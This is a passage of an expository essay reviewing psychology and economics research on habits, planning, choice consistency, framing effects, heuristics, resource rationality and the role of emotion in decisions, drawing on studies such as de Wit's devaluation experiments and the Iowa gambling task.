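Daw and colleagues found that people did some of each. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, which fits the model-free learner, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which a purely model-free learner would ignore. The best description was a weighted average of the two values, with a median weight of 61% on the model-free value and 39% on the model-based one. Applying those weights to the example gives:

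| Learner | Value of A after a win via the rare screen | Value of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| Model-based | 0.575 | 0.675 | B |
| Mixture (61% and 39%) | 0.68 | 0.57 | A, but less strongly |

The 61% weight describes how two estimates combine within a choice in this game. It doesn't mean that 61% of the choices were habitual, or that people act out of habit 61% of the time. The weight also varied a good deal from person to person.

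The game also gave people little reason to plan. Planning helped most when one option paid 75% of the time and the best option on the other screen paid 25%. Even then, someone who always chose the right symbol would reach the better screen only 70% of the time and win 60% of rounds, compared with 50% for someone who chose symbols at random. The advantage was usually much smaller, and in the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning gave no advantage in the original task. Players who didn't plan may have been sensibly saving effort, so the result is weak evidence that people would plan as little when planning is more useful.

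### One system or two

Evidence for two separate systems comes partly from rats. Damage to some areas of a rat's brain impairs goal-directed action while habits survive, and damage to other areas impairs habits while goal-directed action survives. The human evidence separates the systems less clearly. Daw and colleagues scanned people as they played and looked at the ventral striatum, an area that researchers had associated with model-free prediction errors. Its activity reflected both the model-free and the model-based learner, although they had expected it to reflect only the model-free one. People who planned more in their choices also showed more of the model-based signal.

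Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help to train habits. A person could work out what to do, store the answer and later act on it without planning again, so a reactive behaviour may be the product of earlier reasoning. For example, a commuter who takes the same route without thinking may have compared several routes carefully ten years ago. Someone who looked only at today's journey would call it habitual and miss that reasoning.

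Treating "model-free" as another word for "habit" is also a problem. De Wit and colleagues discuss two studies that gave people both the two-step task and a devaluation test. People who relied more on the model-based strategy adjusted better when an outcome lost its value. Reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how well people adjusted, whereas it should have predicted worse adjustment if model-free learning were the same thing as habit. The two-step task seems to be a reasonable measure of planning, but behaviour that it doesn't attribute to planning isn't necessarily habit.

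### Reward, punishment and the urge to act

Pavlovian responses affect human choices too. *Pavlovian impatience* describes an inborn tendency to approach when we expect a reward and to withdraw when we expect a punishment. For example, seeing a drink can prompt someone to take a sip even after they have decided to go to bed sober.

This is hard to test because in ordinary life people usually have to act to get a reward. Researchers therefore use a go/no-go task, which pairs both acting and holding back with both reward and punishment. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) used this kind of task in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*. *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* describes a version with four pictures. To win money, the player should press a button for one picture and not press for another. To avoid a loss, the player should press for the third and not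 press for the fourth. The correct response gives the better result 80% of the time, and the wrong response 20% of the time.

An unbiased learner should find all four conditions equally easy. Someone with a Pavlovian bias should have trouble holding back to win and acting to avoid a loss, because the inborn response is wrong in both cases. *Pavlovian impatience* reports robust evidence of such biases from tasks of this kind. A player who keeps pressing when they should hold back to win can expect money on two trials in ten instead of eight.

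*Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* reports that the strength of the bias seems to be a fairly stable feature of a person. But the bias is only an influence on learning, and it is much milder than whatever made Hershberger's chicks chase their food away. These experiments support the claim that inborn reactions affect what people do, but they don't show that such reactions usually override goal-directed behaviour.

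### Trying to give people habits

Long practice makes rats insensitive to whether they still want the food they are working for, but this effect has been surprisingly hard to reproduce in people. Until 2018 only one experiment had produced it, a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues in which people pressed keys for snacks. After eating as much of a snack as they wanted, people who had trained for one day pressed less for it, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

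De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through practice. The last two attempts were replications of the 2009 experiment, one in New York and one in Amsterdam.

| Experiment | People | Shorter and longer practice for each cue | Reason to respond | How the researchers removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | 2 or 33 trials | Avoid an electric shock | Unplugged the electrodes on one wrist |
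| 1B | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials | Avoid a loud noise | Took away one earpiece |
| 2 | 43 | 32 or 160 trials | Win coins worth points | Said that some coins now cost points |
| 3A | 64 | 12 or 72 blocks | Earn M&Ms or Fritos | Let people eat one until they wanted no more |
| 3B | 51 | 16 or 96 blocks | Earn M&Ms or popcorn | Let people eat one until they wanted no more |

In all five experiments, people responded less once the reason to respond was gone, and longer practice made no reliable difference to how well they adjusted. In the shock experiment, responses to the cue for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the cue for the connected wrist. In Amsterdam, the group with more practice had pressed keys over 11,000 times on average and adjusted as well as the group that had pressed them about 2,100 times.

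Experiment 1B came closest to showing an effect of practice. People with 48 trials of practice adjusted less well than people with 4, but people with 96 did not, which is hard to explain if repetition builds habits steadily. The last three experiments gave moderate statistical evidence against any effect. Their results were about four times as likely if practice made no difference to how people adjusted as if it did.

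De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. Participants made some responses for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments. One diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, so three days of training may be far too short. Or healthy adults may form habits quickly but override them when the task is simple and they have time to think. The original experiment took place inside a noisy brain scanner, which might have made habits harder to override. The replications' instructions also differed slightly, reminding people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack.

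### Habits that show when people hurry

*The evaluation of devaluation* reports that two other groups later repeated the snack experiment and again found no effect of practice. Both groups suggested that most people were already responding as habitually as they could after minimal training, so more practice could not make their responses more habitual.

*The evaluation of devaluation* offers nearly the opposite explanation, that many of these apparent habits were never habits. Snacks make poor experimental rewards because researchers can't force anyone to eat until full, and some people are embarrassed to eat a lot in front of others. Participants may also be unsure what they are supposed to do in the game. Someone who keeps pressing because they still want a few more M&Ms is pursuing a goal. A preregistered experiment, whose plan was fixed in advance, therefore replaced the snacks with money,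 and it also found no effect of practice.

If the first explanation of the null result is right, people in these experiments were acting on habit almost from the start, whereas the second implies that they were acting on goals throughout and the experimenters had misjudged what they wanted. The money experiment supports the second explanation, but a better devaluation procedure cannot rule out habits that take months to form.

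Contingency degradation avoids some of this trouble because participants don't have to stop wanting the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later less likely. People who had practised for three days reduced their pressing as much as people who had practised less. Hershberger's chicks mostly could not make this kind of adjustment, but a hungry chick looking at food is under much more pressure from instinct than a person pressing a key for a reward.

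The best evidence for practised habits comes from making people respond quickly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people learned two sets of responses and switched between them. Those who had practised one set heavily favoured it more than people with moderate practice did, but mainly when they responded in about half a second to a second. The difference largely disappeared when responses took two and a half to three seconds.

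This suggests that practice does leave people with automatic responses, and that slower, goal-directed control usually corrects them if there is time. That would explain why so many tests that gave people plenty of time found no sign of habit. But a time limit alone does not always reveal one. In Amsterdam, de Wit and colleagues added a final test that showed each cue for only 0.8 seconds and told people to respond only for the snack they preferred. People pressed for the preferred snack on about 22 of 27 occasions and for the other snack on fewer than 3, with no difference between the practice groups. The instruction was very clear, which may have made the habit easier to resist.

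### From the laboratory to daily life

None of these experiments measures how much of daily life is reactive. They create situations in which habit and purpose lead to different actions, but in daily life the two usually lead to the same one. Someone who brakes at a red light out of habit also wants to avoid a crash. An observer can't tell whether habit or purpose caused the action unless the person suddenly has a reason to do something else, which is rare on most days.

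A person can fail a devaluation test because of either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. This distinction matters for research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one earlier study, patients did as well as healthy people on the shock task after brief training but worse after longer training, which looked as if they formed habits too fast. De Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have formed the same habits, but only the healthy group could override them. A survey of everyday lapses would have the same problem, because lapses don't show how many habits a person overrode that day.

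The laboratory also distorts the balance between reactive and goal-directed behaviour, probably in both directions. Experimenters explain the rules, remove distractions and give people one thing to think about, all of which favour deliberate control. But the tasks are dull and the stakes small, so people have little reason to think hard. Three days of training with an unfamiliar symbol is also a poor model of a habit built over years, such as driving the same route for twenty years.

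Researchers have also studied habits in everyday life. Diary studies show that people's stated intentions poorly predict actions they have repeated many times. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. Their habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room. This experiment is close to a devaluation test, and it showed the insensitivity that researchers had trouble producing in the laboratory. However, the researchers measured the strength of the habit by asking people about it, and people have only limited insight into what they do automatically. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the same people choose a job or raise their children.

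## Tests of how consistently people choose

The habit experiments only work if the researchers know what people want, which was hard to establish even with snacks. Economists avoid this problem by recording what a person chooses at different prices and checking whether any single set of preferences could explain all the choices. This measures how consistent the choices are, whatever the person's preferences.

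### A shopper who contradicts herself

Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on apples and bread.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $12 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $12 | $9 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and had $3 left for more food. She chose the first basket anyway, so she seems to prefer it. In week 2 she passed over the first basket in the same way, so she seems to prefer the second. If she would always rather have more food than less, no fixed set of preferences explains both choices.

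The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions like this. A basket A is directly revealed preferred to a basket B if she chose A when B cost no more. A is revealed preferred to B if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. The axiom then requires that

if A is revealed preferred to B, A costs at least as much as B at the prices at which she chose B.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy this axiom if and only if they maximise some well-behaved utility function, meaning a rule that scores every basket and gives larger baskets higher scores. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, many functions can fit the same choices, so a person can pass the test without revealing exactly what she wants.

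Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains it using an efficiency level, e, between 0 and 1. At level e, choosing one basket counts as evidence that the person prefers it to another only if the other basket cost no more than e times what the person spent. The CCEI is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In both weeks, the basket that the shopper rejected cost 9/12 of what she spent, so her CCEI is 0.75, and she may be wasting as much as a quarter of her budget.

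The index misses one kind of contradiction. If the rejected basket had cost exactly $12 in week 1 and still $9 in week 2, her choices would violate the axiom. But any e below 1 would remove the violation, so her score would still be 1.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that varied between rounds. Each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out.

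The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions in a person's choices. In a 2011 version of the paper, Choi and colleagues report that 23% of people made no inconsistent choices, and that simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. Most people were therefore far more consistent than random choosers, though not close to perfectly consistent. People over 65 and people with less income or education scored lower.

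Consistent people were also richer. Choi and colleagues looked at the person in each household who was most involved in its finances. Households where that person scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding measures of past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness barely changed the estimate. The link could still reflect something they didn't measure, and the sample was fairly small, with 517 households in the main analysis. Wealth may also make people more consistent, by giving them more practice at this kind of choice.

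People can choose consistently and still choose badly. Someone who spends all his spare money on drink, whatever happens to prices, can satisfy the axiom perfectly while ruining his life. A player can also do badly within the experiment and get a perfect score. Suppose a player can have 50 points in the blue account or 100 in the red. Red is better, because both accounts are equally likely to pay out. A player who puts everything in blue in every round wastes money, but still scores 1 because the choices fit a preference for blue points.

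Choi and colleagues tried to detect this by adding a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and recalculating the score. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733, partly because a longer list of choices offers more chances for contradiction.

A high score doesn't prove that someone reasoned carefully, either. A player who always puts equal amounts in both accounts is perfectly consistent and never has to think about the exchange rate.

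It is also unclear whether consistency is a general trait. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of supermarket purchases by 1,055 people in southern China with the same people's choices in an experiment like the Dutch one. The average consistency scores were almost identical (0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment), but a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other.

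The supermarket scores may be too noisy to settle the question. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's choices among the budgets and found that the real choices were reliably more consistent than the shuffled ones for 77% of people in the experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket. Even so, when another 302 people did three experimental tasks in one session, the correlations between their consistency scores on the tasks were only 0.25 to 0.41. Choi and colleagues interpret their score as a sign of decision-making ability that applies in many areas of life, but these correlations suggest that any such ability only partly explains how consistently people choose.

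### The same choice in different words

People with consistent preferences should make the same choice however the options are worded. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read the outcomes as numbers of lives saved, and another read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths.

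| Description | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

The programmes are the same in both rows. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university staff and doctors.

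Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain why people's choices depart from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each final outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Losses matter more to them than equal gains, and they give too much weight to small probabilities.

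Suppose that the value of saving x lives is √x, and the value of losing x lives is −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or about 14, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth 1/3 × √600, or about 8, so a person would choose the certain option. When the same outcomes are described as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400 = −20, while a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths is worth 2/3 × −√600, or about −16, so the person would choose the gamble. Counting losses double would not change either preference.

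In another of their problems, 150 people made two choices at once:

- $240 for certain, or a 25% chance of winning $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Of the participants, 73% chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which is better in every respect, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. People can evidently recognise the right answer when they see the totals, so the first group's mistake was failing to add up the options. People made similar choices when the money was real.

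These effects have survived replication better than many in psychology. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues gave 17 of the financial choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. With the results pooled, 94% of the choices replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between pairs of choices. Most effects were smaller than in 1979, and the weakest was the switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses. The disease problem was not among these choices, but Klein and colleagues repeated it in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) and found an effect about half as large as the original.

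Prospect theory describes how people tend to choose, but it does not fit everyone. It could account for 91% of the pairs of choices in Ruggeri and colleagues' study, but expected utility theory could also account for nearly half of those. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues found in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries* that choices between options people read about were more open to cultural influence than choices between options they had learned about from experience.

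### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists explain such errors with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 thinking is fast and effortless, while type 2 is slow and uses working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. According to the theory, type 1 thinking produces the first answer, and people need type 2 thinking to notice and correct the mistake.

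Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) object in *The Mythical Number Two* that the features of each type don't reliably occur together. For an experienced driver, for example, steering a car is fast and effortless but also deliberate, so it has features of both. Evans and Stanovich (2013) had already answered earlier critics who made the same point. They argued in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that the only essential difference is that type 2 thinking requires working memory. This makes the theory easier to defend, but it also means that a quick answer is not necessarily a type 1 answer, or a wrong one.

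Experiments have also challenged the idea that slow thinking corrects fast mistakes. In *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bago and De Neys had people answer bat-and-ball problems in a hurry while remembering something else, then let them think and answer again. Many of those who were right the second time had already been right the first time.

In dual-process theory, type 1 thinking is a much wider category than drives. It includes reading a word at a glance and a chess master's immediate sense of a good move, neither of which comes from hunger, fear or the wish for status. People sometimes cite the theory to support the claim that most behaviour comes from drives, but that doesn't follow even if most thinking is type 1.

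### Intelligence and rationality

Some of these errors don't seem to come simply from a lack of intelligence. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) compared university students with higher and lower scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test that correlates strongly with intelligence tests. Framing, sunk costs and anchoring (when an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it) affected both groups about equally. Students with higher scores did better on some other tasks, including ones where people are prone to probability matching.

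Stanovich and West explain the difference by what a task demands. On intelligence tests, people are told to reason and given a clear problem. A student who reads only one version of the disease problem has no sign that anything is wrong, so they may never use their ability to reason. On this view, intelligence is largely the ability to reason well when reasoning is needed, and rationality also requires noticing when it is needed. Consistent with this view, CCEI scores in the Dutch study had a correlation of only 0.19 with scores on a three-question test that includes the bat and ball problem.

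The two traits are probably less separate than this suggests. University students have a fairly narrow range of intelligence, which tends to hide correlations. Stanovich, West and Toplak later developed a long test of rational thinking, described in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), and scores on it correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. That test includes reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, where intelligence helps, so how separate the traits appear depends heavily on what counts as rationality. These correlations describe differences between people and do not measure how far the whole species is from the best possible reasoning.

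### Simple rules for real environments

Park (2023) points out in *The evolution of human cognition* that if biases cause systematic errors, it is puzzling that humans evolved them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer answers that many biases are not really errors. He calls a rule of thumb ecologically rational if it works well in the environment where people use it, even when it breaks a rule of logic or probability.

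One such rule is take-the-best. To guess which of two German cities is larger, a person first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether either city is the capital. If that doesn't distinguish them, she checks the next, perhaps whether either has a team in the top football league. She decides on the first clue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest.

*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) compared the take-the-best rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. The comparison used 20 sets of real data on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. With few examples to learn from, regression had fitted chance patterns that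 did not recur, and the simpler rule had less room to do this.

Gigerenzer also argues that experimenters may misjudge what their questions mean. The words people choose carry information. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive is probably encouraging the operation, while one who says that 10% die is probably urging caution, so it is sensible to respond to them differently. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than the gamble. Tests with the wording "exactly 200" have given mixed results.

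This reply is a good argument against the assumption that using less information is always worse. It also fits the no-free-lunch theorem, because take-the-best succeeds only where its assumptions suit the data. But take-the-best beat regression by three percentage points, and regression should do as well when there is more data to learn from. The comparison also doesn't show that people use the rule. People's reading of the question can't explain their choices in the pair of gambles either, since 73% chose a combination that was worse however they understood it. Gigerenzer could say that people seldom face such pairs in ordinary life, but Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people often make decisions separately that they would reverse if they looked at them together.

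A rule that suited past environments can also fail when someone designs an environment to exploit it. First estimates are usually informative, but that doesn't help a customer when a shop takes advantage of anchoring by showing a high "original" price next to the sale price.

### The cost of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend human reasoning differently. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), they argue that we should judge a mind by how well it uses the limited time and computing power it has. The best way to think is the one that maximises

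expected value of the resulting action − cost of the thinking

Suppose a woman will win $10 if she picks the faster of two queues. The left queue is faster 70% of the time, but she doesn't know that. She can recall random past visits one at a time and pick the queue that was faster in most of them. Recalling each visit takes time worth 15 cents to her.

With one memory, she picks the left queue 70% of the time. With three, she picks it if at least two favour it, which has a probability of

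0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

She wins 70% of the time when she picks left and 30% when she picks right, so with three memories her expected winnings are $10 × (0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3), or about $6.14.

| Memories | Chance of picking the left queue | Expected winnings | Cost of time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $5.00 | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | $5.80 | $0.15 | $5.65 |
| 3 | 78% | $6.14 | $0.45 | $5.69 |
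| 5 | 84% | $6.35 | $0.75 | $5.60 |
| 25 | 98% | $6.93 | $3.75 | $3.18 |

She does best to stop after three, even though she will then pick the wrong queue more than a fifth of the time. If time didn't matter, she should keep remembering for as long as she could. An observer who ignored the value of her time would call her careless. Vul and colleagues (2014) make the general argument in *One and Done?*, and show that very few samples are often enough when a decision is quick and unimportant.

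This approach is very hard to refute in general, because almost any mistake looks reasonable if we assume that avoiding it would have taken enough effort, and nobody can observe that effort directly. Particular versions can be refuted, however, if researchers specify the available ways of thinking, and the time and effort each takes, before they look at the behaviour. Lieder and colleagues did something like this with anchoring. They assumed that people start from the anchor and adjust in small steps, each of which takes time. If so, people should stop sooner and stay closer to the anchor when delay is heavily penalised, and adjust further when mistakes are heavily penalised. Their 2018 experiments supported both predictions.

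The pair of gambles is harder to explain this way. Adding up the options takes perhaps a minute, yet people still chose the worse combination when real money was at stake. Lieder and Griffiths could reply that people didn't know the sum was worth doing, and that checking every pair of decisions would take a lifetime. That may be right, but they would need to estimate how often such checks lead to better choices.

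If resource rationality succeeded completely, it would show that people think efficiently with the brains they have, but it would not answer the level claim. Legg and Hutter's measure concerns what an agent achieves, so an ant that made perfect use of its tiny brain would still score low. Success would also weaken one argument for the drives claim, because a quick, inaccurate judgement can be a sensible way to pursue a goal.

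### Goals that people don't check

Laboratory tests give people a well-defined choice, but Anna Salamon's essay *Humans are not automatically strategic* is about an earlier stage, when people decide what to do with their time. It reports observations, not experiments. Salamon claims that people seldom ask what they are trying to achieve, how they would know if they had achieved it, or which methods have worked for others. Her examples include people who enter long training programmes "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type with two fingers for hours a day but never try a typing course.

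She compares people who pursue goals ineffectively to an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Most ways of pursuing a goal are also ineffective, and she thinks neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that work. She therefore sees no need for a special explanation such as fear of success. She adds that understanding something in words does not automatically change what motivates us. For example, she knows that a tall building's glass floor is safe, but she would have to walk across it many times to stop being afraid.

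Some of Salamon's examples are hard for resource rationality to explain. A few hours of research takes little time compared with years of training for the wrong job. But nobody has counted how often people skip such checks, and memorable failures are easier to collect than ordinary successes. Salamon also guesses, without giving data, that perhaps 5% of people reason well enough to see the value of her advice once someone points it out.

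Another possibility is that the stated goal is not the real one. *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition* (2026) asks why someone who says they want to learn Chinese downloads Duolingo, a language app, and why someone who says they want to get fit chooses the most fun and sociable exercise. If they mainly want to enjoy themselves, they may be choosing quite well. An experiment could help separate the explanations by showing people, without any effort on their part, that another method would serve their stated goal much better. Those who sincerely wanted the goal but had never checked for a better method should tend to switch, while those who mainly wanted to enjoy themselves should carry on.

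## Studies of what emotion does to decisions

People who download a language app must want something, whether to learn Chinese or to have fun. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone can never produce such a desire. If he was right, every action needs a passion, and reason and passion cannot be rival sources of behaviour.

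### Reason and passion

Hume was attacking a tradition that Mattey's commentary on the section traces back to Plato and the Stoics, in which reason and passion fight for control of a person and reason ought to win. His argument goes roughly like this:

- Reason works out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, and what causes what.
- Neither kind of knowledge moves anyone who doesn't care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market.
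- Only an impulse can oppose another impulse. Since reason produces none, it cannot hold a passion back either.

Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought that when reason seems to restrain a passion, a calmer passion is actually restraining it, and that people mistake calm desires, such as kindness to children, for reason because they hardly feel them.

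For Hume, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason if it involves neither mistake. Hume's test is close to the standard of instrumental rationality.

Hume's argument depends on a narrow meaning of reason. Someone who thinks reason can also judge which ends are worth having would reject the first step. His "passion" is also much broader than emotion, since it includes desires that cause no disturbance. The argument therefore shows at most that an agent needs ends, not that it needs fear or anger.

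He also claimed that passions give way as soon as we see our mistake. If he wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and someone convinces him that it isn't, he stops wanting it. This is often true of fruit, but Salamon still feared the glass floor even though she knew it was safe.

Hume's argument is a problem for the drives claim, which contrasts drives with reasoning about goals. Someone who grabs a biscuit and someone who plans a week of meals are both acting on hunger, but only the second has reasoned much about it. The claim is interesting only if it means that people seldom reason about how to satisfy their drives or which to put first.

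### Emotion as an interruption

People have many goals but can attend to only a few things at a time. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon asked how such slow planners could survive in an unpredictable world.

He described the mind as working through a hierarchy of goals. Walking to a distant address, for example, consists of walking a block, crossing the road and repeating both until the person reaches the right block. The mind leaves a goal after achieving it, doing well enough, running out of time or trying everything it knows. Other goals wait in a queue. Waiting works for hunger if the hunger starts early enough to leave time to find food, but a person has to interrupt the current task to avoid a falling rock.

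Simon therefore thought that the mind also needs a part that keeps checking for urgent events while the rest works, and that can set the current goal aside when it finds one. He identified this interruption with much of what people call emotion. A loud noise, a bodily need or an alarming memory can set it off, and the response may be elaborate. For example, a trained soldier who hears an aircraft approaching carries out a series of planned actions.

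The same system causes trouble if the alarm never stops, because it keeps interrupting the response too, and the person cannot do anything organised about the original danger. Practice usually reduces the need for interruption. A new cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced one can talk and balance at the same time. Other people are among the least predictable things around us, and Simon thought this was why social life is so emotional.

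Simon's paper presents a theory with no new experiment to test it, and he acknowledged that it probably doesn't explain the emotion people feel when listening to music. He argues well that a limited mind needs some way to drop what it is doing. He doesn't settle whether the interruption has to feel like anything, since he was mainly concerned with its effect on goals. Later theories developed the idea, including one by Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) that also traces emotions to interruptions and conflicts between goals.

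### Patients who decide badly

If emotion helps people to decide, those who lose part of it should decide worse. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, near the midline. Many had normal intelligence, but according to *Emotion-based learning*, a review of this research, they repeatedly entered unsuitable relationships and business deals. Some lost their careers and money.

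Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. He proposed that when people consider an option, their body or brain reproduces some of the emotion they have learned to connect with its likely result. This marker steers them away from bad options and toward good ones, and can do so even when they don't notice it. He thought the patients could still reason about their options but had lost these markers.

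The Iowa gambling task tests this kind of decision in the laboratory. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and choose cards from four decks. They win something with every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance.

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalty | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
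| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per winning card as the other decks, but players who keep choosing them lose money overall. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues measured how much players sweated before each choice. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they thought was going on.

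Before healthy players could say which decks were good or bad, they began to sweat more when about to choose from the bad ones, and to prefer the good ones. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th. The patients never developed the extra sweating, and continued to choose badly even when they knew which decks were bad. The researchers concluded that unconscious signals guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that without these signals, knowledge may not be enough for people to choose well.

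### What the players knew

The first of these conclusions depends on what players knew, and the questions in 1997 were vague. Researchers asked players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, so a player with a tentative idea might not have mentioned it.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students much more specific questions than the 1997 study had, including how they rated each deck and what they expected to win or lose from it. Another 20 students answered the 1997 questions, and their results matched that study's main findings. With the more specific questions, most players showed that they knew a good strategy from the first time they were asked, and they reported a good strategy more reliably than they followed it.

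Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best up to then, because a losing deck can look good early on. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first ten cards, but the tenth also costs $1,250, so the player is $900 ahead after nine cards and $250 down after ten. A player who likes deck B after five cards is making a sensible judgement. In a later analysis, Maia and McClelland (2005) used the final results instead, and at least 80% of the students knew by the 50th card that the $50 decks were better.

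The sweating may also reflect how much is at stake rather than serve as a warning against a bad choice. The bad decks in the original game were the more variable ones. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues that made the good decks more variable, and players then sweated more before choosing those. Damasio's group replied that a bodily signal could be positive in one game and negative in the other. That is possible, but then the player could not know from sweating alone which deck to avoid.

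These results don't prove that conscious knowledge guided the players, who might have chosen for some other reason and worked out their answers only when someone asked. Maia and McClelland didn't measure the students' sweating, so they couldn't use it to settle the question either. They claim only that unconscious signals aren't needed to explain the choices.

### Why the patients failed

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their hypothesis is about emotion helping thought, and that whether the signals were conscious had never been the main point. They argued that the main support for the hypothesis comes from patients who know what to do and still don't do it.

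Maia and McClelland explain those patients' choices differently. The bad decks look best at first, so players have to abandon a choice that has been paying well. People with this kind of brain damage also have trouble doing that in much simpler games. In one, they could report that the rewarded and penalised patterns had swapped, but they didn't change their behaviour. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the Iowa cards so that the bad decks no longer began well, patients did about as well as healthy people.

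This is a serious problem for the original account, because patients without emotional warnings should have failed the shuffled game too. Its bad decks were just as bad. Bechara and colleagues answer that stopping a response that used to be rewarded also requires an emotional signal. But Maia and McClelland point out that the damaged area connects directly to the striatum, a brain area involved in choosing actions, so the signal need not pass through the body. The same damage could prevent sweating and, independently, make it hard to switch decks.

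Damasio's account is that the patients lack feelings that would have steered them away from bad options, while the other account is that they have trouble changing a learned response, which looks more like a problem of control. On either account, someone can reason correctly about a choice and still make the wrong one.

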